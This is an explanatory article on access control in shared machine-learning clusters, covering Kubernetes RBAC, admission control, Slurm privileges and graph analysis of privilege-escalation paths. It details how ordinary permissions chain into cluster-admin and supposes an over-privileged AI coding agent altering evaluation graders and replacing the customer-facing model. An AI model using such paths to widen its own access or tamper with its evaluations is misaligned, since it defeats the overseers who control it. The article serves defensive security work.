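# Access control in shared machine-learning clusters and the risks of cluster-wide administrative rights

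## What a shared machine-learning cluster is and who uses it

A shared machine-learning cluster is a group of computers that many people and programs use as a single pool, with common control software that assigns their work to machines. AI developers use such clusters to prepare data and to train, test and serve models to customers, often on the same hardware. The software's access controls determine who may read, start, change or delete what. Most users need only a few of these permissions, but administrators have all of them across the whole cluster. Anyone who gains an administrator's rights, whether a person, a program or an AI agent, can usually reach every team's data, models and test results.

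### Why developers pool their accelerators

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do many of a neural network's calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. A team that bought enough GPUs for its biggest experiment would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so organisations tend to buy one set for everyone to share. The university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored in autumn 2024 had 319 GPUs in 89 machines. Over ten days, 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several.

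Pooling alone did not keep that hardware busy. Average use of the GPUs' computing capacity was 29%, and half the jobs averaged under 5%, partly because each job reserved whole GPUs for a fixed period regardless of how much it used them. Company clusters do somewhat better. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median of about 52% for Microsoft's production clusters. Sheinberg and colleagues favour running several jobs on one GPU, which would save money but also put the work of people who may not know each other on the same chip.

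Some training runs need all their accelerators in one cluster and do not split easily across several. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave this reason in *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025) for raising the limit on its cluster service to 100,000 machines, enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs.

A pool also lets a developer move capacity between uses. Google Cloud recommends concentrating computing power in as few clusters as possible, so that customers can shift it between serving, research and training as demand changes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this on some of the largest clusters that Amazon hosts, which also contain ordinary processors for preparing data, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*. At Amazon's Project Rainier, a data-centre complex spread over three US states, Anthropic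 was training models on some of the chips in the evening and pausing those runs by day, when customers' requests increased, as Albergotti reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025).

Shared clusters run a wide mix of jobs. On the cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), which serves a language-model project, most jobs are small, but large jobs use most of the GPU time. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that one cluster at a large organisation received more than 28,000 jobs in a week. That is too many to review by hand, so software has to accept or refuse each one according to set rules.

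### The parts of a cluster

Kubernetes, an open-source system, is the most widely used control software of this kind. In a survey by its host foundation, CNCF (2026), 66% of organisations that host generative AI models used Kubernetes for at least some of their inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. But 44% of organisations in the same survey did not yet run AI work on Kubernetes, and the university cluster above uses Slurm, a job scheduler common in scientific computing. The terms below are from Kubernetes.

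Each machine in the cluster is a node. The control plane is the software that receives every management request and determines what runs where. In Kubernetes, it includes an API server, which receives every request to create, read or change something, and a data store, which records what the cluster contains. It also includes a scheduler, which picks a node for each new piece of work, and controllers, which watch the cluster and change it on users' behalf, for instance by replacing failed work. On every node, an agent called the kubelet starts the work and keeps it running.

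That work runs in containers, each of which packages a program with the files it needs. Containers on a node are isolated from one another but share the node's kernel, the core of the operating system. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, which consists of one or more containers that start together on one node and share storage and a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, people normally submit a larger object, such as a job (work that ends) or a deployment (a service that should stay up), and a controller creates the pods from it.

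A namespace is a named division of the cluster to which objects and permissions can belong. Namespaces do not nest, and an object belongs to at most one. Some objects belong to none, including nodes and persistent volumes (pieces of durable storage). Kubernetes' *Namespaces* says that a cluster with a few to tens of users need not think about namespaces at all, so a fair number of small clusters presumably have no meaningful internal divisions.

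Running software also needs an identity, which Kubernetes calls a service account. Each service account belongs to one namespace. A pod with no assigned service account gets the namespace's default one, which can do almost nothing until somebody grants it more permissions. The pod then receives a token, a short-lived credential that proves its identity to the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the API server has no accounts for people by default. An outside login system authenticates them, and the API server uses the name it receives from that system.

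Finally, a secret is a stored credential, such as a password, token or key, that workloads read from the cluster. By default, Kubernetes stores secrets unencrypted in its data store. Kubernetes' *Secrets* also warns that anyone who can start work in a namespace by creating a pod can use that right to read any secret there.

### One model's way through the cluster

Picture a developer with one Kubernetes cluster and four namespaces: data, training, evaluation and serving. Five identities send requests to it.

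| Identity | What it is | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A person | Start preparation jobs in data; start notebooks and training jobs in training |
| Evaluator | A person | Run tests in evaluation and maintain the tasks and graders there |
| Administrator | A person with the built-in role cluster-admin | Perform every action on every object in the cluster |
| Deployment pipeline | A service account for automated release software | Replace the running model in serving |
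| AI coding agent | A service account for a language-model program that writes and runs code | Start jobs and read logs in training |

The pods that these five start run under further service accounts, one for each namespace.

The researcher starts building the model by submitting a job in the data namespace to prepare a dataset. A controller creates the job's pods, and the scheduler assigns them to nodes. The program in the pods removes duplicates and unusable text, then writes the result to shared storage. It runs under the data namespace's service account. The API server checks the researcher's own identity only when deciding whether to accept the job. After that, the program's access depends on the service account's rights, which may be narrower than the researcher's or much wider.

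The researcher next uses a notebook, an interactive page for typing code and seeing the result at once. Because a person is typing, it is easy to overlook that the code can act under a different identity. The code runs in a pod in the training namespace, and if it calls the API server with the pod's token, the server records the training service account as the caller. A colleague who opens the same notebook can act with the same rights. The coding agent also works in this namespace, where it writes small experiments and submits them as jobs under its own name.

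Once an idea looks promising, the researcher submits the full training job. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) reports that on the clusters behind GPT-3, a new job could create many hundreds of pods at once, and a single pod often filled a whole node. In the largest jobs, if one pod died, the whole job stopped and restarted from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually of whatever else the run needs to resume. The training service account needs to read the dataset and write checkpoints.

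Those checkpoints go to shared storage, which namespaces only partly divide between teams. Most jobs at OpenAI read their data and checkpoints from blob storage, a service for large files that, in a typical cloud set-up, has its own permissions, separate from the cluster's. Two teams with separate namespaces can therefore still have access to the same storage bucket if its permissions are too loose. Where a cluster uses persistent volumes instead, a tenant's claim on a volume belongs to a namespace, but the volume itself does not.

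The evaluator then starts an evaluation job. Its pods load the checkpoint, run the model on a set of tasks, and send the answers to a grader, which is a program or another model that scores them. The evaluation service account needs permission to read checkpoints and write results, but not to change checkpoints. The training service account doesn't need access to graders.

If the results are good enough, the deployment pipeline authenticates with its own service account and sends the API server a request to replace the model in the serving namespace. New pods start there, load the approved checkpoint under the serving account, and respond to customers, who have no Kubernetes identity.

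No step on this path requires the administrator. The administrator creates the namespaces, grants the rights and repairs the nodes, and could in principle do this without ever accessing the model.

### Tenants who trust each other and tenants who do not

A tenant is a team, customer or workload that shares a cluster with others but should be isolated from them. Kubernetes has no built-in tenant object, so an administrator has to assemble the separation from namespaces, permissions and network rules. How much separation is needed depends on who the tenants are. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* distinguishes two common cases. In one, teams in the same organisation share a cluster, often with direct access to it and some trust in each other. In the other, a company runs workloads for many customers, who use its product over the network and never see the cluster.

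People in the field speak of soft tenancy where weaker isolation will do and of hard tenancy where tenants do not trust each other. The Kubernetes guidance treats the two as ends of a spectrum and gives different advice for each end. For teams, it calls for permissions that confine each team to its own namespaces, for quotas on what each may consume, and for network policies, which limit which pods can talk to which. The last of these matters because by default every pod in a cluster can talk to every other. For untrusted code it recommends sandboxing, which means running each pod in a virtual machine or behind a substitute kernel so that an escape from the container does not land on the node. Dedicated nodes for each tenant are another option, and in extreme cases so are separate clusters. (Virtual clusters, which give each tenant its own control plane over shared nodes, lie somewhere between.)

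A working group of the Kubernetes project warned users in 2021 that a fresh installation is not secure and that each tenant's namespace must have its own permissions, network policies and quotas. Google Cloud tells customers that Kubernetes cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants. For untrusted work on accelerators, it recommends a dedicated node for every pod, with accelerators that no other pod uses. This is sound advice, but it gives up some of the savings that led people to pool the hardware, which is probably one reason why clusters tend towards weaker isolation.

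In the example cluster, the researcher and the evaluator are soft tenants. The AI coding agent is harder to classify, because it works for the training team with a colleague's permissions but runs a lot of code that no person has read. Evaluation jobs raise the same problem whenever the model under test writes and executes programs. The Kubernetes project recommends sandboxes for code that should be presumed malicious. Even if this standard seems excessive for an agent's routine work, the alternative is to give a program the trust that colleagues earn by being identifiable and accountable.

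### Three older ideas about dividing rights

The principles for granting these permissions are much older than Kubernetes. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) described two of them. One is least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the rights its task needs, which is why the evaluation pods in the example can read checkpoints but not write them.

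Separation of duties is the rule that no single identity can both perform a sensitive action and approve or check it. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a related principle, separation of privilege, which holds that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys rather than one. In the example, the researcher has no permission to change anything in the evaluation namespace, because a person who wants the model to score well should not also control the graders. The administrator's role breaks this rule, because one person with cluster-admin can train a model, alter its test and release it.

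Both rules depend on knowing who acted. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a principal, and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. This is the argument for giving the coding agent its own service account. If it used the researcher's login, the cluster's records would list the actions of both under one principal, and nobody could give the agent fewer rights than the researcher.

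The third idea is the confused deputy, a privileged program that is tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates source code, the right to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

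Hardy points out that the compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra right. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not keep them apart when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the file, and could not produce one for a file the user had no right to use.

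Least privilege would have helped only in part. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. The deployment pipeline in the example has the same problem. It must be able to replace the model in serving, so removing its other rights does not protect that model from a researcher who can choose which checkpoint the pipeline installs.

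## How a request is allowed or refused

In Kubernetes, the API server enforces the rights of all five identities in the example. When the researcher starts a job or the pipeline replaces a model, the server runs three checks on the request before changing anything. Authentication establishes who sent the request. Authorisation determines whether that identity may perform that kind of action. Admission control then examines the content of the object being created or changed. Each check uses different information, so a restriction that is easy to enforce at one may be impossible at another.

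### One job and three checks

Suppose the AI coding agent submits a small experiment as a job in the training namespace and sends its token with the request. An administrator can set up several ways of authenticating, such as tokens and client certificates (signed files that prove an identity), and the API server tries them in turn until one succeeds. If none does, it refuses the request with error 401. A request with no credentials can be accepted as anonymous unless an administrator has turned this off. By default, an anonymous request can read only some public information about the cluster.

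Successful authentication yields a username and often a list of groups, which the later checks rely on. Those checks can't distinguish an agent using its own token from someone who has stolen it. Permissions are also linked to a user only by the text of the username. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that if a user is deleted but their permissions are left in place, anyone who can create a new user with the same name inherits them.

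At the authorisation stage, the API server checks the username and groups, the action, the type of object and the namespace. In this example, the coding agent is asking to create a job in the training namespace, which it is allowed to do. If it had tried to read logs in the evaluation namespace, the server would have refused with a 403 error. The server does not check the job's contents at this stage, so its decision can't depend on which program the job runs, how many GPUs it reserves or which service account its pods will use.

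A cluster can have several authorisers, and according to Kubernetes, a request can proceed if any one of them approves it. Many early clusters had policies that gave every service account full access. If an administrator leaves the old authoriser running beside a stricter new one, those accounts keep full access.

Admission control does inspect the job's contents. Its modules can change the job, for instance by adding a default memory limit, or reject it. If any module rejects the job, the request fails. A module could refuse the agent's job because its pods would run under a more powerful service account or have access to the node's own disk. But admission control applies only to requests to create, change, delete or connect to something, not to reads, so no admission rule can protect a secret from an identity that has permission to read it.

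If the job passes, the API server stores it. A controller then creates the job's pods, sending a new request for each one. These requests go through the same three checks, but they come from the controller, so the authorisation stage can no longer base its decision on the agent's name.

### The authorisation rule

The usual authoriser is role-based access control, or RBAC, which Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes in full. A role lists permitted actions on types of object. A binding gives that role to people, service accounts or groups, either in one namespace or across the cluster. For an identity *u*, an action *v*, a type of resource *r* and a namespace *n*, the rule is:

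Role-based access control (RBAC) allows a user to perform an action on a resource in a namespace if and only if there is a binding that includes the user, has a role that permits that action on that resource, and applies to either that namespace or the whole cluster.

For a request to be allowed, a binding must include the identity making the request, its role must permit the action on that type of resource, and it must cover either the resource's namespace or the whole cluster. A binding also includes an identity if it names a group the identity belongs to. Access to a resource outside every namespace, such as a node, requires a cluster-wide binding.

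One suitable binding is enough to allow a request, and RBAC has no deny rules, so adding a binding never removes a permission. To give the agent access to everything in training except secrets, an administrator has to list the permitted types one by one. Having only grants keeps the rules simple, since their order doesn't matter and they can't conflict. Showing that the agent can't read a secret is much harder than showing that it can, because somebody has to check every binding that names the agent or any of its groups, rather than find one that grants access.

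A role can permit reading a pod's logs without permitting changes to the pod. It can also be limited to named objects, so the deployment pipeline's role could cover only the deployment that serves the model. However, a role cannot restrict the creation of new objects by name, because the name may not be available to the API server when it authorises the request.

Where a role applies depends on its binding, so an auditor cannot judge its reach from the role alone. An administrator can define a role for the whole cluster but bind it in a single namespace, in which case it grants rights only there. If the administrator binds the same role cluster-wide, it grants rights in every namespace, including any created later.

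### One binding too many

The table below shows each identity's permissions in each namespace of the example cluster. A dash means no access. The last two rows show the coding agent's permissions if it receives one more binding, either narrow or broad.

| Identity | data | training | evaluation | serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Start preparation jobs | Start notebooks and training jobs | – | – |
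| Evaluator | – | – | Run tests; maintain tasks and graders | – |
| Administrator | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Deployment pipeline | – | – | – | Replace the running model |
| AI coding agent | – | Start jobs; read logs | – | – |
| *Agent with "edit" bound in data* | **Read and change most objects** | Start jobs; read logs | – | – |
| *Agent with "edit" bound cluster-wide* | **Read and change most objects** | **Read and change most objects** | **Read and change most objects** | **Read and change most objects** |

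Suppose the agent's experiments keep failing because of broken preparation jobs. To let the agent repair them, the administrator gives it "edit", a built-in role that allows reading and changing most objects, including secrets. Binding the role in the data namespace changes one cell of the table. If the administrator mistakenly binds it cluster-wide, all four cells in the agent's row change. The agent can then alter the evaluator's graders, if these are objects in the evaluation namespace, and replace the model that customers use.

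The mistake is easy to miss because no other row changes. The researcher still has no access to the evaluation namespace, so a review of the researcher's permissions would find nothing wrong. The administrator cannot add a rule to keep the agent out of evaluation, and deleting the agent's original narrow binding would not remove that access. The administrator has to find and delete the cluster-wide binding, then create a narrower one.

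A binding to a group can change several rows at once. Kubernetes' RBAC guide ranks the ways of granting rights to running software from safest to most dangerous, starting with a role for one application's own service account, then one for the namespace's shared default account, then one for all the service accounts in a namespace. The guide discourages giving even a limited role to every service account in the cluster. In the example, a cluster-wide binding of the read-only role "view" to that group would let both the pipeline and the agent read most of the objects in evaluation, though not its secrets. If every service account had cluster-admin, anyone who could create a pod would control the cluster.

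Still broader groups exist for all authenticated users and for everyone who can reach the API server without logging in. In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) checked the bindings in more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to such built-in identities.

### What a namespace leaves out

Even a perfect table of this kind has no column for objects that belong to no namespace. Besides nodes and persistent volumes, these include cluster-wide roles, storage classes (which describe the kinds of storage on offer), the namespaces themselves, and resource definitions, which add new types of object to Kubernetes. Machine-learning software often uses a resource definition to add a "training job" type that several teams share. Anyone with permission to change the definition can change it for all of them, and deleting it deletes every object of that type in every namespace.

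One tenant's data can reach another tenant even when RBAC is configured correctly, because a storage volume can outlast a tenant's claim on it. When tenants share a storage class, Kubernetes advises administrators to have the cluster delete each volume after use, so that it cannot pass to another namespace with the previous tenant's data on it.

The authorisation rule also doesn't cover network traffic between pods, which is unencrypted by default and doesn't go through the API server. Any pod can reach any other unless a network policy forbids it, so a training pod with no rights in the evaluation namespace can still send requests to a grader that listens on the network. The cluster's naming service helps the pod find the grader's address, because by default the service answers queries about services in every namespace.

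An administrator can close these paths with network policies, preferably by blocking all traffic between pods and then permitting what each tenant needs. But the policies have no effect unless the cluster's networking software supports them. Unsupported policies are worse than none, because the administrator may believe that the tenants are separate.

Some of these protections also depend on the namespace's labels. A network policy may admit traffic from any namespace with a certain label, and labels can determine how strict the cluster is about the pods it accepts there. An identity allowed to modify its own namespace can change those labels to weaken its own restrictions, without editing a role or binding.

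### Refusing a request because of its content

Because RBAC cannot make exceptions or inspect an object's contents, administrators use admission control to set finer limits. Cesarano and Natella (2025) note in *KubeFence* that RBAC can let a user manage pods but can't restrict which settings the user chooses for them, and some of those settings give access to the underlying machine.

Cesarano and Natella suspected that most workloads never need the risky settings. They traced 49 known Kubernetes vulnerabilities to the source files changed by the fixes, then ran 6,580 of the project's own tests and recorded which code each one used. Only 29 tests used code in those files. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no test used the code behind 46 of the 49 vulnerabilities and a test suite is not a sample of what organisations run. Their second experiment is more persuasive. It tested a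 tool that works out which settings an application needs from its installation templates and blocks requests that use any others. The tool stopped every exploit and misconfiguration in their catalogue and added about 50 milliseconds to a management request. The method suits standard software with published templates, but it would be harder to apply to research jobs, whose code and settings may change every day.

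*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal for changing Kubernetes, gives several reasons for not letting the authoriser read the object in a request. Some requests contain no object. Decoding an object takes processor time and memory, so an attacker with no permissions could exhaust the server by sending large objects, even if the server refused every request. Admission modules can also rewrite the object after authorisation, so the authoriser might approve something different from what the cluster stores.

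The usual workaround is to grant too much in RBAC and restrict it in admission control. If the agent should start only jobs that run under its own low-privilege account, the administrator permits it to create any job in training and writes an admission policy that refuses jobs that would run under any other account. Käldström points out that this is easy to get wrong, because the agent will have too much access for a time unless the policy is active before the grant is made and stays until after it is removed. The agent can't see the restriction by querying its own permissions, and finds out about it only when a request is refused. Administrators can't safely let team leaders write these policies, because anyone who can create one can block every change to the cluster.

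Käldström proposes conditional authorisation instead. The authoriser would evaluate as much of a rule as it could from the identity, action, type and namespace. For the agent's job, these would all match, but the authoriser wouldn't yet have the job's service account, so it would return a condition that the request be allowed if that account is the agent's own. The API server would check the condition at the admission stage, when it has the object. It would still refuse an identity with no relevant permission before decoding anything.

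This would remove most of the awkwardness, but administrators cannot rely on it yet. An experimental version was first planned for Kubernetes v1.36, and Käldström's later revision of the proposal moved the target to v1.37. Kubernetes v1.37 came out in August 2026, but Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) reports that a developer was still adding support to the API server in September. The first version would also not cover read requests.

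### Identities with no effective limit

Even the scope of cluster-admin depends on the binding. A cluster-wide binding gives full control of the cluster, while a namespaced binding gives full control of only one namespace, including the right to delete it. The built-in "admin" role, meant for use within a namespace, allows its holder to create roles and bindings there but not to raise the namespace's quota. A count of the people who "have admin" on a cluster is therefore hard to interpret without checking their bindings.

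Administrators can write equally broad roles by accident, using wildcards. A wildcard in a role stands for every action or every type of object, including those that don't exist yet. If a company later installs machine-learning software that adds its own object types, an identity with a cluster-wide wildcard rule will immediately have full access to them, although nobody decided to grant it. Kubernetes recommends listing specific types and actions instead, which takes more work and occasionally breaks something when the software changes.

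Members of the system:masters group skip the authorisation checks altogether, because the API server's source code gives the group unrestricted access. They keep this access even if every binding that mentions the group is removed. The API server also does not send their requests to any outside authorisation service that the organisation has connected to the cluster.

Kubernetes needs some identity of this kind, since the first administrator of a new cluster has to grant permissions before anybody has any. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that someone who combines the group with client certificates can create administrator credentials that nobody can revoke. The certificate records its holder's membership of the group, and the API server has no list of cancelled certificates. To end this access, the organisation has to wait for the certificate to expire or replace the authority that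 signed it, which also affects everyone else's certificates. Some clusters create such a certificate by default for emergencies, so an organisation may have one without knowing who holds a copy.

Admission control still applies to these requests, but until recently it offered little protection against them. Ordinary admission policies are objects in the cluster, so a sufficiently privileged user can delete them. These policies can't block their own deletion or modification, because Kubernetes does not apply them to changes in admission policies, in case a faulty one locks everybody out. In v1.36, Kubernetes (2026) introduced policies that the API server loads from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests. Nobody can remove these through the API, and they can block the deletion of other policies. Sharma, Tineo and colleagues (2026) report in *Kubernetes v1.37* that the feature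 reached beta in August.

This is probably the most useful recent change for a developer that worries about its own administrators, since it can block requests even from users with cluster-admin rights. However, anyone who can edit files on the control plane's machines can change the policies, so they restrain administrators only if the organisation gives that access to other people. Admission control also does not check reads, so an administrator can still read every secret in the cluster.

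### Permission to grant permissions

An organisation may want a team leader to create roles and bindings for a single team. To make that safe, Kubernetes lets a user create, change or bind a role only if the user already holds every permission in it, over at least the same scope. For example, a team leader who can't read secrets in the training namespace can't write a role that includes reading them, even with permission to create roles there.

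Three special permissions get around this. "Escalate" allows a user to add permissions they don't hold to a role. "Bind" allows a user to assign an existing role without holding its permissions. An administrator can limit "bind" to particular roles, which makes it a reasonable way to delegate. For example, a team leader might be able to give colleagues only "edit" or "view" in the training namespace. If the administrator leaves out the list of roles, the team leader can bind any of them, including cluster-admin. This gives the team leader full control of the training namespace if they can create bindings only there, or of the whole cluster if they can create cluster-wide bindings.

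The "impersonate" permission lets one identity send requests as another, with that other identity's rights. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to work from a weak account and impersonate a stronger one when they need to, so that they don't accidentally delete something important. This doesn't protect against theft, because anyone who steals the weak account can impersonate the stronger one too.

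Traditionally, permission to impersonate a user in Kubernetes has allowed everything that user can do. *KEP-5284* proposes a constrained form that needs two permissions, one to impersonate a specific identity and another for the action performed as that identity. A program could then be allowed to impersonate a user to list the pods in one namespace, but not to delete them. Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*, reports that this feature has been in beta since v1.36 and that its tracking page now has a label for neglected work, so cautious organisations may not adopt it for some time.

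These are the permissions that most obviously let someone gain others. Several ordinary-looking permissions, such as the right to create pods, can do the same when someone combines them.

### The equivalent in Slurm

Slurm, the job scheduler on the university cluster described earlier, has no namespaces. Users belong to accounts, which in Slurm are groups that share an allowance of computing time, and a few people have higher privilege levels. Slurm's documentation defines these levels roughly as follows.

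| Level | What it allows | Nearest thing in Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Everything in Slurm, plus control of the machine itself | Control of the control plane's machines |
| Administrator | Changing anything in the scheduler, as root could | cluster-admin |
| Operator | Managing all users and accounts, appointing other Operators, reserving machines | No close equivalent |
| Coordinator | Adding users to one account, changing its limits, cancelling its jobs | "admin" in one namespace |
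| Ordinary user | Submitting and cancelling one's own jobs | A narrow role in one namespace |

A Slurm request goes through comparable checks. A helper service attaches a credential with the sender's operating-system user ID, and the scheduler verifies it. Slurm then checks the user's level and account. A site can also install a plugin that alters or rejects jobs based on their content, much as admission control does.

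Slurm's privilege levels are coarser than Kubernetes roles, and an error in enforcing one of them can be serious. In May 2025, SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, released fixes for a vulnerability, CVE-2025-43904. In the affected versions, a coordinator, who was supposed to manage one group's members and limits, could promote a user to Administrator and so give that user control over every group's jobs. Kubernetes has a rule against granting permissions one does not hold, which is intended to prevent this kind of promotion, but Slurm's accounting system had failed to enforce an equivalent limit. An attacker had to be a coordinator or have stolen a coordinator's login. However, a coordinator is often the person who looks after a research group's computing allowance, and a university may have dozens of them.

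File permissions on shared storage, not Slurm's levels, decide who can read a dataset or a checkpoint. They specify whether a file's owner, its group and everyone else may read or change it. A Slurm job normally runs under the user ID of the person who submitted it, so the operating system applies that person's permissions to the job. If a researcher leaves a checkpoint folder open to everyone, any user of the cluster can copy the model, whatever Slurm account they belong to.

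This arrangement avoids the Kubernetes problem of jobs that have wider rights than the people who submit them. But a coding agent then needs its own user ID, with suitable permissions on the shared folders, because it could read and change every file that a researcher can if it used that researcher's login.

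## How small permissions add up to control of the cluster

A table of permissions shows what each identity can do under its own name, but not what it can do after using one of those permissions to act as another identity. A chain of such steps is called an escalation path. In some clusters, such a path leads from an ordinary notebook to cluster-admin.

### Effective power

To find these paths, an auditor can draw the cluster as a graph. Each identity is a point, and an edge from *u* to *w* means that *u* can obtain the rights of *w*. Let Direct(*w*) be the permissions that the RBAC rule gives *w*, and let Reach(*u*) be *u* itself plus every identity that *u* can get to by following edges. Then:

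Effective(*u*) = the union of Direct(*w*) over every *w* in Reach(*u*)

A program can compute Reach(*u*) by starting with *u*, adding every identity one edge away, then every identity one edge from those, until a round adds nothing new. RBAC has no deny rules, so an attacker never loses a permission by taking on another identity. The set can only grow, so the search ends after at most as many rounds as there are identities.

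Some steps toward control of the cluster need the combined permissions of two identities. For example, one account might be able to relax a namespace's restrictions by changing its labels, while another can start pods there. A careful search for the next step therefore pools the permissions of every identity reached so far.

### Where the edges come from

Most edges are side effects of features that a cluster needs. Software has to run under some identity, so whoever creates a pod can name any service account in the same namespace, and RBAC doesn't check whether the creator is entitled to use it. The pod can also mount the namespace's secrets and storage. Permission to create jobs or deployments has the same effect, because controllers create pods from them. Kubernetes therefore recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust and warns that boundaries within a namespace are weak.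 In the example cluster, giving the coding agent its own service account in the training namespace keeps the records clear, but it does little to stop the agent and the researcher from using the rights of each other's workloads.

Applications also need to read their secrets, and a secret may contain the credentials of another identity in the cluster or of a cloud account outside it. Permission to list secrets ("list") is as dangerous as permission to read one ("get"), because the list includes their contents.

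Another edge comes from the right to request tokens. Kubernetes creates short-lived tokens on request so that software doesn't have to keep a permanent one. An identity that can request tokens for a service account can act as that account at any time, requesting a new token whenever one expires.

Someone has to be able to change role bindings, but an identity with unrestricted "bind" permission and the right to create cluster-wide bindings can give itself cluster-admin and then take over every other identity.

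A few permissions are easier to overlook. Someone who can create arbitrary persistent volumes can create one that exposes a node's own disk, which contains other containers' data and the kubelet's credentials. Someone who can both request and approve certificates for logging in to the API server can obtain one in any name, including that of a Kubernetes component. Someone who controls the outside programs that the API server calls during admission control can read every object sent to them, and sometimes alter it.

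### Five identities, with one edge removed

Take the five identities of the example cluster with their original permissions. Suppose that the coding agent's service account belongs to the training namespace and the deployment pipeline's to serving. Suppose also that the administrator has made two convenient grants. The agent may start load tests in serving, to measure how quickly the model responds, and the pipeline may create any binding in the cluster, because it sometimes installs software that needs rights of its own. The graph then has these edges:

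| From | To | Permission behind the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | AI coding agent | Start jobs in training |
| AI coding agent | Deployment pipeline | Start load tests in serving |
| Deployment pipeline | Administrator | Create any binding, cluster-wide |
| Administrator | Everyone | cluster-admin, which includes impersonation |

The evaluator has no edge to any of the other four.

The search starts from the researcher and adds the agent in the first round, the pipeline in the second, the administrator in the third and the evaluator in the fourth. The researcher can therefore reach all five identities, although the permission table lists only the right to start some jobs and notebooks in two namespaces.

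Now suppose the administrator moves the load tests to a separate namespace, which removes the edge from the agent to the pipeline. The researcher then reaches only two identities, their own and the agent's, although neither the researcher's permissions nor the pipeline's have changed. The next table compares this change with an alternative by counting the identities that each identity reaches, including itself.

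| Identity | All edges | Without agent → pipeline | Without pipeline → administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI coding agent | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Deployment pipeline | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Administrator | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the load tests keeps the researcher away from the model that customers use, but anyone who breaks into the pipeline still gains control of the whole cluster. Restricting the pipeline's bindings leaves the administrator as the only identity with full control, though the researcher can still replace the customers' model. If there were time for only one change, restricting the pipeline would probably be better, because it protects against break-ins wherever they come from.

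This simplified graph omits the service accounts that each namespace's pods normally run under, and each edge is either present or absent. It also has no edge for a confused deputy, such as a pipeline that installs whichever checkpoint the researcher chooses.

### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

The search also treats the edges as fixed, but identities in a real cluster can create new identities and bindings. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could determine, for any such system, if a right might eventually leak.

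Their model is a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects also count as objects. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs a sequence of basic operations that add or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

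Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks and replaces these rights, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

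This doesn't make the safety of any particular cluster unprovable. Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers have to study restricted systems or individual cases, and they solved one restricted case themselves. If every command performs a single basic operation, the shortest route to a leak takes at most about

*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1

steps, where *g* is the number of different rights and |*S*| and |*O*| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. An algorithm can therefore check every possible route. The bound exists because commands test only for the presence of rights, never for their absence, so deleting something can't help an attacker. But the restriction is too severe for real systems, as the paper admits. Creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations.

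The take-grant model, which other computer scientists developed in response, is more useful. It represents the system as a graph. The "take" right lets a subject acquire any right that another holds, and the "grant" right lets it pass on its own. Two more rules let subjects create objects and give up rights. An algorithm can decide safety in this model in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create unlimited objects. But the four fixed rules can't express many real restrictions, such as an admission policy that refuses a job because of its contents.

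Both approaches need an assumption about who is trustworthy. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trustworthy subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, because an administrator can always give rights away. The edges in the example likewise show what the researcher can obtain without the administrator's help.

### Tools that search for attack paths

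Auditing tools make a similar compromise, using a fixed list of edge types to search for paths quickly. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube*, for example, reads a cluster's objects through the API server and converts them into a graph. Auditors can then explore the graph in BloodHound, which security specialists already use to find attack paths in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. The graph helps auditors work out where an attacker who controls a given pod could go next, whereas ordinary scanners can list roles that contain wildcards or workloads with risky settings.

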